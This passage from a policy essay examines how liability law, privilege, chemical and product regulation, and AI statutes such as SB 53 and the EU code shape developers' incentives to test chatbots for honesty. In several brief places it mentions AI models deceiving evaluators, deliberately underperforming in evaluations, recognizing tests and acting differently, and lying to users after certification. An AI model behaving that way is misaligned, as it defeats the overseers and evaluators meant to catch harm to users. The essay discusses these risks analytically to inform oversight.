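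The column is making a prediction, and it names no developer that has already toned anything down. It also concerns public warnings more than private tests. If a chief lawyer persuades an executive to stop talking about the end of the world, the company's researchers can still keep testing its models. The effect on research would come later, if staff learned that the company would never publish a bad result and began to doubt that producing one was worth the effort.

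VandeHei and Allen also give the opposing argument that developers can tell juries they spoke openly about the dangers and worked to reduce them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make a fuller version of this argument in *Catastrophic Liability*. They believe thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure and makes its models safer.

Kierans and colleagues base part of their argument on how American courts define negligence. Courts consider what other companies do, but they can still find a whole industry careless. In the standard example, a 1932 case, a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo and held the owner responsible. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary guidelines, such as those from the American standards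 agency NIST for managing AI risks, may already have legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what is reasonable.

The same reasoning may well apply to neutral questioning. Suppose the medical chatbot company asked five neutral questions about each of 10,000 common pairs of drugs, at one cent per question. The questions would cost $500, much less than one hospital stay for internal bleeding. (The figures are invented, and checking the replies would cost more.) The company couldn't easily defend itself by showing that its competitors didn't ask either. The reasoning is harder to apply to a probe that works poorly and needs specialists to build.

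Kierans and colleagues also draw on the nuclear industry. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that comprehensive records of how an operator manages its risks can significantly reduce its liability and make it easier to get insurance and financing. They contrast this with a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which allowed serious problems to persist while the paperwork remained in order.

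The comparison is useful, but it makes AI developers look better than they should. A nuclear operator has inspectors and can't refuse to examine its reactor, so its main choice is between good records and bad ones, while an AI developer can often choose to have no record at all. American law also caps a nuclear operator's liability for an accident, but not an AI developer's. The opinions of judges and insurers are also weaker evidence than a comparison of what well-documented and poorly documented companies paid.

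The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kierans and colleagues are describing a *responsible* developer, which presumably fixes the problems it finds. For that developer, a record of a problem and its repair is probably worth having. VandeHei and Allen are describing companies that warned of a danger and sold the product anyway. A developer that expects to release its model on schedule regardless of test results is like those companies, and has reason to fear its own records. In a race like the one the Raine estate describes, developers may often be in that position.

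### Testing under legal privilege

A developer might have its lawyers run the tests to try to learn the truth about its model without creating evidence. Attorney-client privilege can cover an expert whom lawyers hire to help them understand technical facts so they can give legal advice. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers who handle cyberattacks routinely organize investigations this way. A developer could ask to set up an honesty evaluation the same way, with the lawyers hiring the testers, receiving the results and deciding who else may see them.

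This plan has three weaknesses. The first is that courts generally refuse to protect work that a company would have done anyway. In the Capital One case, the bank had to hand over the report on its data breach partly because it would probably have commissioned much the same report even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. A developer that tests every model before release would have trouble arguing that one of those tests was legal advice.

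Privilege also works best when few people see the results, but the engineers who train the chatbot need the details to repair it. If the lawyers tell the engineers only to "improve answers about drug combinations", the engineers may fix the wrong thing. But if the lawyers share the full results, a court is more likely to treat the evaluation as ordinary engineering.

A company also can't keep its tests secret and rely on them in court. OpenAI's defense in *Raine* depends on its testing, so the estate's lawyers will want to see how OpenAI did that testing and what it found. A company that discloses only its favorable tests may also have to disclose privileged ones on the same subject, if fairness requires a court to consider them together. Developers therefore have to give up the protection when good tests would help them most.

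Privilege might still lead to more testing overall. An executive who refused an open evaluation may approve a confidential one, and if the company then fixes the chatbot, its users benefit even though they never learn why. The experience with cyberattacks is discouraging, though, because lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements.

### Whether any developer has dropped the work

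Ramakrishnan makes one of the most detailed arguments that lawsuits discourage AI developers from investigating risks, but he names no developer that has abandoned honesty or interpretability research for this reason. He argues from incentives and the history of other products, which is a reasonable way to predict how developers will behave but doesn't establish that any have behaved that way.

Developers have reduced this kind of work for other reasons. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into meaningful parts. They had tried using the tool to detect harmful requests, but simple linear probes did better. Publishing the negative result helped other researchers, and the team continued working on interpretability.

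OpenAI is a more worrying example. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. He criticized the company's priorities and did not mention lawsuits. This suggests that a developer under commercial pressure can neglect this research even when legal risk is not a factor.

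The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders would be unlikely to find one. The lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers became public only after a leak, many lawsuits and a ruling on privilege. If lawyers have given similar advice at an AI developer, it is probably in files that no opposing lawyer has read.

The clearest proof that a developer looked less because of legal risk would be a message that tied a specific evaluation to a specific legal fear, sent before the company cancelled that evaluation. Testimony from the researcher who proposed the evaluation would be nearly as good, especially if the company had already paid for it and had no better use for the staff. An evaluation missing from a system card would prove very little by itself.

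Researchers could also look for a pattern across companies. Suppose an American court ruled that developers are liable only for falsehoods they specifically knew about. If developers then published 40% fewer honesty results but only 5% fewer coding results (both figures are invented), a general decline in publishing would explain only a small part of the drop in honesty results. The evidence would be stronger if developers outside the United States, who were less exposed to the ruling, showed no similar change. The comparison would still cover only what companies publish, and a developer might keep testing in private.

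Interviews could help with that. Schwarcz and his colleagues used them to learn about missing cybersecurity reports. A similar study could ask developers' safety researchers whether a lawyer has ever told them not to run a test, not to write up a result, or not to send it to the people who could fix the model.

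## Can the law require developers to investigate?

Companies in other industries often have to look for problems they would rather not find. Some regulators treat a company as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have shown, and others won't let a company sell a product until it submits test results. AI developers face much weaker duties. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws clearly requires a developer to check whether its chatbot's everyday answers match what the model believes.

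### Treating a company as knowing what it should have found

Many American laws apply to people who "knew or should have known" a fact. "Should have known" is called constructive knowledge, and one of the clearest examples is in consumer product law. A company that sells consumer products in the United States must notify the government immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerously defective. If this were the company's only duty, it would have an incentive to throw complaints away unread.

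The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) closes that loophole with a rule on imputed knowledge, 16 CFR 1115.11. The rule treats a company as knowing any information that reaches an employee who could be expected to appreciate its significance. It also treats the company as knowing what it would have known "if it had exercised due care to ascertain the truth" of complaints and similar reports. That includes whatever a reasonably quick investigation would have found, which the Commission normally expects to take no more than ten working days.

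The Commission probably has no authority over a medical chatbot, but legislators could copy its rule. Suppose they did, and the head of product canceled Monday's honesty evaluation after an employee warned him about the two drugs. Under willful blindness, the injured user has to prove what the head of product believed and why he canceled the evaluation. Under the copied rule, she would only have to prove that a careful company would have checked the warning, and what the check would have found. Having an engineer read the results to the lawyers by phone wouldn't protect the company, because the engineer's knowledge would already count as the company's.

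The rule works less well when nobody has complained. The Commission's list of information a firm should study includes quality-control data, lawsuits, reports from independent laboratories, and some information the firm should have obtained but didn't. But the duty usually begins when something comes to the firm's attention. The user with internal bleeding may never suspect the chatbot, so the company may receive no complaint to investigate.

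Someone also has to work out what an investigation would have found, so a rule like this for AI would have to require developers to keep old models for testing.

### Judging the statement instead of the company

Evans and colleagues propose prohibiting "negligent suspected-falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognized as such. Applying this standard would not require establishing what anybody knew.

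Evaluators would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything known when they judge it. They would then decide whether the error was negligent, mainly by comparing the system with others. In the paper's example, an AI system that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim was negligent if nearly every other system built for similar work would have described the hats more accurately or said it didn't know.

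Under the proposal by Evans and colleagues, a system's weakness or carelessness would not excuse a false statement, because otherwise an unscrupulous company could deploy a system that only seemed weak. Missing information can be an excuse, but if the developer should have supplied it, they would hold the developer responsible as if the system had made the statement knowingly, which is a form of constructive knowledge.

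They also describe a numerical version. Human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each give a statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the statement breaks the rule if both scores fall below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the evaluators give "these drugs are safe together" a score of 0.02. If the benchmark systems score it 0.1, the chatbot has broken the rule. If they score it 0.6, the mistake was beyond the technology of the day and the company is not at fault. (The scores are invented.)

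A regulator who simply averaged such scores would let a few half-truths count for as much as a plain falsehood. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring severity as

(1 − accuracy)^a,

where a larger *a* gives more weight to the worst statements. With *a* set at 1, the drug answer is about twice as bad as a statement scoring 0.5. With *a* set at 3, it is more than seven times as bad.

The comparison fails if every system makes the same mistake. If every company trains its chatbot to reassure people, all the chatbots may call the drugs safe. The evaluators could train their own comparison system, though Evans and colleagues warn that doing this for many subjects would be expensive. They also worry that whoever decides what counts as true could come under political control and use that power for censorship or propaganda. That danger is small for a drug interaction listed in every pharmacology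 textbook but large for a disputed claim about an election.

A rule against dishonesty would have a different weakness, because a developer could satisfy it by training the model to believe the falsehood. The chatbot would then pass an honesty evaluation even though its false answers still put users in hospital. Under the standard that Evans and colleagues prefer, the model's beliefs do not affect liability, so a developer could study them without adding to its legal risk.

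### "No data, no market"

European chemical law takes a more direct approach. Under REACH, a 2006 regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year generally has to register it before selling it in the European Union. The relevant article is titled "No data, no market". Registration requires safety data, and the requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that register the same substance have to share data and costs, which addresses the problem Wagner observed, that competitors can otherwise use one firm's research for free.

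Under the original US Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that existing data were insufficient. It also had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and many people were likely to be exposed. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide it. Companies had to tell the EPA about new chemicals before making them, but did not have to test them first.

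| | REACH | The original US act |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first? | The company, by supplying data | The EPA, by justifying a test |
| What happened if nobody did anything? | The company could not sell the substance | The company could keep selling it |
| Result | Companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the final deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018 | By 2005, the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews |

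The American figures come from a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The report also found that a rule requiring tests could take the EPA two to ten years to complete, and that only about 15% of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data. In 2016 Congress allowed the EPA to order tests without first finding a risk.

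This is the strongest evidence that a duty to test can work, because the industries on both sides of the Atlantic were similar but the laws gave them very different defaults. However, the number of registrations doesn't show how good the data is. German government scientists who checked files on the highest-volume chemicals reported in 2018 that about a third failed to meet the requirements, although companies were already selling the substances.

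A similar law for chatbots would forbid a company to release one for medical use without honesty test results, and could require more testing as the number of users grew. Neutral questioning would suit such a law well because any developer can do it, but probes would be a poor fit for now. Regulators have accepted protocols for measuring whether a chemical irritates the skin, but none for deciding whether a probe has detected a belief.

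### Making it easier to win without the company's evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives developers less to gain from not testing, though it doesn't require them to test. It covers software, including AI, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or knew about the defect. Member countries have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date.

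She does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

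A company that never ran an honesty evaluation has no results to disclose. A court can order it to compile documents from evidence it already holds, but probably can't order it to carry out a new study. Another presumption matters more here, because it applies if the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to prove otherwise, but this will be hard without any tests.

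The company also has a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the contradiction about the drugs when five neutral questions would have revealed it. The defense might succeed if finding the problem required a probe that nobody had yet invented. Member countries can choose not to allow this defense.

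The directive may not cover a chatbot's advice at all. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise distinguishes information from products. The chatbot company would argue that its answer about the drugs was only information. The user could reply that the software malfunctioned, because the same program gives the right answer to a neutral question. That would be a stronger argument than the newspaper's reader had, but no EU court seems to have ruled on it.

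### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. As written, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would do little about the two drugs.

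| Clause | What a large developer must do | Does it reach the false answer about the drugs? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, 22757.12(a) | Publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk | No, the harm is too small and of the wrong kind |
| Transparency report, 22757.12(c) | Summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results for each new model | No, unless the developer chose to assess this |
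| False statements, 22757.12(e) | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework | No, the chatbot's answer concerns neither |
| Incidents, 22757.13(c) | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | No, deceiving a patient doesn't qualify |

A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Bleeding in sixty patients after sixty separate conversations would probably not meet the definition.

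Developers must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible, because having to report every bad result can discourage testing. But developers have no duty to look for such deception outside tests, and the 15-day reporting period doesn't begin until they discover it. California has no equivalent of the consumer product rule, under which the period would begin when a careful developer would have known.

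The ban on false statements comes closer to constructive knowledge. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments added an exception for statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But the exception applies only if the statement was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that its model has never tried to deceive the people monitoring it, although nobody has checked. The executives may sincerely believe this, but they would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

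A developer could avoid that difficulty by saying less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, readers debated whether the ban gives companies another reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. One commenter thought the ban still did more good than harm, because the law probably also forces developers to publish fairly detailed statements on the subject. That answer is persuasive for catastrophic risk, but nothing in the law requires developers to publish anything about everyday honesty, so they can still say nothing about it.

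### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House accord

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the two states' similar laws as an emerging national standard for transparency about the most advanced models. Both laws concern extreme harms, and neither contains a general requirement to test a chatbot for honesty.

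Illinois goes further with SB 315, the only one of the three states' laws to require annual independent audits, which begin on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must report on whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements. A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also prohibited developers and auditors from having a financial stake in each other and from making any payment depend on the audit's result.

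The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. For honesty, the shift is smaller than it sounds, because the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the law and with a framework the developer wrote itself. If the framework doesn't mention honesty evaluations, a developer that ran none could pass every audit.

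The EU comes closest to requiring tests for deception. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, and to test them adversarially. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The duties in the Act still bind companies that didn't sign the code.

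Signatories must assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. When they look for risks, they must consider a model's abilities and its tendencies, including hallucination and misalignment with human intent. They must also try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming in evaluations or otherwise deceiving its evaluators. A developer could hardly do all this well without testing for some kinds of deception.

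It could still leave out the contradiction about the drugs. Signatories have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and a developer might decide that giving false medical reassurance to millions of Europeans threatens public health. But the developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides there is no such threat, nothing would change unless the European Commission disagreed.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure. Those standards could include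 honesty evaluations, but because the commitments are voluntary, an injured user would have no new claim against a company that skipped the evaluations.

### Higher damages for companies that did not look

Legislatures could leave testing to developers but make them pay more in damages if they hadn't done it. Ramakrishnan suggests several versions. In one, a developer that loses an injury lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident or, in a milder form, if it had not taken reasonable steps to do so. In another, it would owe extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to periodically investigate the kind of risk that led to the injury. Hiring an auditor who studied only biological weapons would therefore not protect a developer from extra damages in a lawsuit about prescription drugs.

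He would go further after a catastrophe, suggesting that legislatures could make a developer's officers and directors personally liable if it had not employed independent investigators. Legislatures could also impose extra penalties on a developer that had not used a safety precaution a comparable company already used, if the precaution might well have prevented the disaster. If that penalty also applied to ordinary injuries, one developer's decision to run honesty evaluations would put pressure on all the others to run them.

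The earlier calculation can show how large the extra damages would need to be. Looking for the flaw cost the chatbot company $3 million. The flaw had a 20% chance of existing and, if it did, a 50% chance of leading to a lawsuit. Suppose the company pays $100 million when a jury blames it for not testing, but only 20% of juries do. Not looking then costs an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million, so the company won't look. Doubling the damages for companies that hadn't investigated raises that average to $4 million, so the company would look.

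The extra damages have to be much larger where victims can rarely prove what injured them. Suppose that under strict liability, a lack of research cuts the chance that a flaw leads to a successful lawsuit from 50% to 5%. A company that doesn't look can then expect to pay 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of the damages. Looking costs 3, so it is cheaper only if a company that hadn't looked would owe more than 300. Under a pure knowledge-based rule, extra damages have no effect, because ignorance is a complete defense. A company that never looked wins the lawsuit, so there is no award to increase. Ramakrishnan's proposals therefore work best as an addition to negligence or strict liability.

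Ramakrishnan would add a legal duty to investigate and give government officials or private experts the power to check that developers investigate properly. This is a change from 2024, when he wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that lawmakers should build on injury law instead. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while the science of AI safety is still young.

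*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) recognizes that companies have an incentive not to investigate their models' risks. One remedy it suggests is for legislatures to require companies to investigate and document those risks. A company that skipped a required test would also be in a weak position if an injured user sued, because courts often treat breaking a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

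### Making the defendant pay for the missing research

All of these penalties depend on a victim winning in court, and people harmed by toxic chemicals often can't win when nobody has paid for the research. In *The Knowledge Remedy*, Lahav (2020) proposes that courts order defendants to provide the missing knowledge.

Wagner (2023) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that requiring companies to disclose what they know isn't enough, because some find it cheaper to control the research than to give up a profitable but harmful product. She wants injury law to give victims tools to force large companies to rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

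A settlement with the chemical company DuPont shows how this can work. People living near its plant in West Virginia sued over a chemical called C8 in their drinking water. Under the settlement, which a court approved in 2005, DuPont paid for research by three independent epidemiologists and agreed not to dispute that C8 could cause any disease they linked to it. About 69,000 residents took part in a health survey. By 2012 the epidemiologists had found probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and in 2017 DuPont and a related company settled about 3,500 claims for $671 million.

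DuPont agreed to this arrangement, so it doesn't prove that a judge could impose one on an unwilling company. The study also took seven years, but an equivalent study of a chatbot would be much quicker and might take only weeks. If users sued because a chatbot had understated the risks of a popular supplement, the court could have independent experts question the model both neutrally and under pressure, and examine its internals if they thought that would help.

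A court-ordered study would show what the chatbot tends to say and whether it contradicts itself, but determining whether the supplement caused a particular heart attack would still take medical research. A judge would also need some threshold for ordering the study, since otherwise anyone could file a weak complaint and get a free investigation of a competitor's model. Lahav's remedy also comes only after people have been hurt, though the prospect of paying for a study that somebody else controls might persuade a company to do its own first.

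### Tests designed to find nothing

The main objection to all these duties is that a company can obey them without learning anything. A company that must run a test or hire an auditor can choose an easy test or an undemanding auditor. A product certified this way may be worse than an untested one, because the certificate will reassure customers and juries.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides some evidence on this question. Employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check those tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning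 sign of discrimination.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but it is at least as likely that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

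The researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Enforcement was weak too. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

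New York City's experience is good evidence that a duty to test fails when companies can decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. It is weaker evidence that the tests themselves are worthless, because the researchers found too few to judge. AI laws have avoided one of the city's mistakes by using thresholds based on revenue and computing power, which a developer can't easily dispute. But the American state laws let developers decide what their frameworks contain, so developers can still choose the test.

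An outsider could choose the test instead. Suppose the medical chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every thousand. A company that tests it on 200 questions has about an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.999²⁰⁰). With 3,000 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. A regulator could therefore set a minimum number of questions and have an independent group write them and keep them secret until the day of the test. This assumes that the questions resemble what patients ask. If they are all neutral exam questions, adding more may not reveal the problem.

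Evans and colleagues also worry that a system might be truthful while evaluators are certifying it and lie to real people afterward. They suggest searching the first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, if the users agree. A sample that size would often miss a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations, so a regulator would want a larger one for a system that gives medical advice.

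The Volkswagen case showed why tests under real conditions matter. For years the company's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognized the laboratory test and reduced pollution only while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but a language model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

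Legislators can also specify that passing a required test does not rule out liability. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defense. If a company passed a shallow official test but ignored an employee's specific warning, a jury could still find it negligent. A constructive-knowledge rule would make a deliberately shallow test even less useful as a defense, because the court would ask what a competent test would have found.

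## How can the law reward developers who look?

Two defamation cases in New York once gave American online services a reason not to read what their users posted. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a columnist posted defamatory comments about a competitor on one of CompuServe's forums, and the competitor sued CompuServe. According to the digital rights group EFF, CompuServe won because it did not review posts before they appeared and did not know about the libel.

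In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage sued the online service Prodigy over anonymous posts on its finance message board. Quartz (2026) reports that because Prodigy deleted some posts to keep the board clean, the court treated it as a publisher, liable for every message it failed to catch. The brokerage did not have to show that anyone at Prodigy had read the posts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022), online services concluded that moderating was risky because a service that checked some posts could be liable for all of them.

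Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. ITIF's *Exceptions to Section 230* (2021) describes its two main provisions. One bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The other protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict objectionable content.

Section 230 removed the penalty for looking, but a site that moderates nothing gets the same protection under the first provision. Large sites moderate mainly because users and advertisers want them to. The statute probably wouldn't protect the medical chatbot company, because its own software wrote the answer about the two drugs, though courts have not settled how the statute applies to chatbots. Other industries have tried different ways of protecting companies that look for problems, and some have decades of results.

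### Lower fines for companies that report themselves

In the 1990s the brewer Coors paid for an expensive audit of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violations without the audit. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how cases like this led to calls to protect companies that audit themselves, and the EPA responded in 1995 with its audit policy.

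Environmental fines have two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The EPA waives all of the first part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and prevents it from recurring. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets a 75% reduction. The EPA can still collect the savings in either case. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify.

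Companies still use the policy. In fiscal 2025 EPA received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering violations at 957 facilities, according to its *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026).

But Pfaff and colleagues found that most of the violations companies disclosed in the policy's early years were minor. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of disclosed violations, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one newsletter, the EPA described 600 disclosed violations, of which 511 were a telephone company's failures to notify local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

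The exclusion for serious harm probably explains part of this pattern, since a company that found a dangerous leak could not count on a waiver. If legislators copied the policy for AI unchanged, a developer could get a waiver for reporting that it filed a safety document late, but not for reporting that its model's answer about a drug put people in hospital. The policy also excludes violations a company detected through monitoring the law already required, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. Unless legislators changed that condition too, a developer would get no credit for anything it found in a compulsory honesty evaluation.

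Later research on the audit policy was more encouraging. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they had found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, which suggests that leniency works best on companies that expect to get caught.

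### An amnesty for unreported studies

American chemical companies must immediately tell the EPA if they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The duty doesn't require them to search for such information, so a company that does no research has nothing to report. By 1990 the EPA suspected that companies were also withholding research they had already done. Some companies complained that the high fines discouraged companies from searching their old files.

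EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies limited penalties if they reviewed their files and handed over unreported studies. A company would pay $15,000 for each study that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others, up to a total of $1 million. A company with only $6,000 studies would reach the limit at its 167th and pay nothing for the rest. A company that wrongly held back a study still faced the full penalty for it.

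The offer brought in about 10,500 submissions from 123 companies, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The program required a separate cover letter for each study or report, so the number of studies was probably similar. These submissions made up nearly two-thirds of all substantial-risk notices the agency received between 1977 and mid-2005.

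This is strong evidence that limiting fines can get companies to disclose hidden findings, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to investigate, because these companies already had the studies. A developer with old evaluation results in its files might accept a similar offer, but one that had never run an honesty evaluation would have nothing to disclose.

A regulator can also limit a company's fines when ordering it to look for violations. After the EPA accused Hewlett-Packard of breaking chemical rules in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other facilities, and the EPA capped the company's liability for the whole audit at $600,000. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* reports that Hewlett-Packard submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which could otherwise have become a million-dollar case. The company paid the full $600,000, probably much less than it would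 have owed without the cap.

### Confidential reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

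The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and investigators can learn from them about near misses that would otherwise leave no record. The number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, and it doesn't prove that the system prevented any crashes. The protection mainly rewards people for passing on what they already know, as the chemical amnesty did. A similar system for AI would help an engineer who had seen the chatbot's answer about the drugs and didn't trust her manager to act on it.

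American law protects a hospital's investigation of its own mistakes. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a specialized safety organization, and courts generally can't make the hospital give that analysis to an injured patient. The patient can still get her medical records, so her lawyer can see that a nurse gave the wrong dose but can't read the hospital's discussion of why.

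In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organizations. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, though that doesn't show that patients became safer. But in 2017 the Supreme Court of Florida held that the protection did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep.

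The same division would suit chatbots well. The injured user would get her conversation, the company's logs and access to the old model, while the engineers' discussion of what went wrong would stay confidential. Unlike the secrecy that lawyers impose after cyberattacks, this protection would still apply if the company shared the analysis with the people who could prevent the next mistake.

### Keeping evidence from the jury

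Fixing a product can look like an admission that something was wrong with it. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 therefore stops a plaintiff from using a repair made after her injury to prove that the defendant was careless or the product was defective. If the chatbot company retrains its model after the user goes to hospital, her lawyer can't present the retraining as proof that the old version was defective. The lawyer may still be able to use it for another purpose, such as rebutting the company's claim that no repair was possible.

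The rule protects less than a developer would want. Courts have generally applied it to repairs but not to the investigations that led to them, so the jury could still see an honesty evaluation the company ran after the injury. It also doesn't cover repairs made before the plaintiff's injury. If a second user got a wrong answer after the retraining, she could use the retraining to show that the company knew about the problem.

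California doesn't apply its version of the rule to strict liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's highest court reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product unrepaired just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning the repair. This reasoning is persuasive for repairs, at least once a flaw has become public, but less so for tests, because a company that never finds a flaw may never face those other lawsuits.

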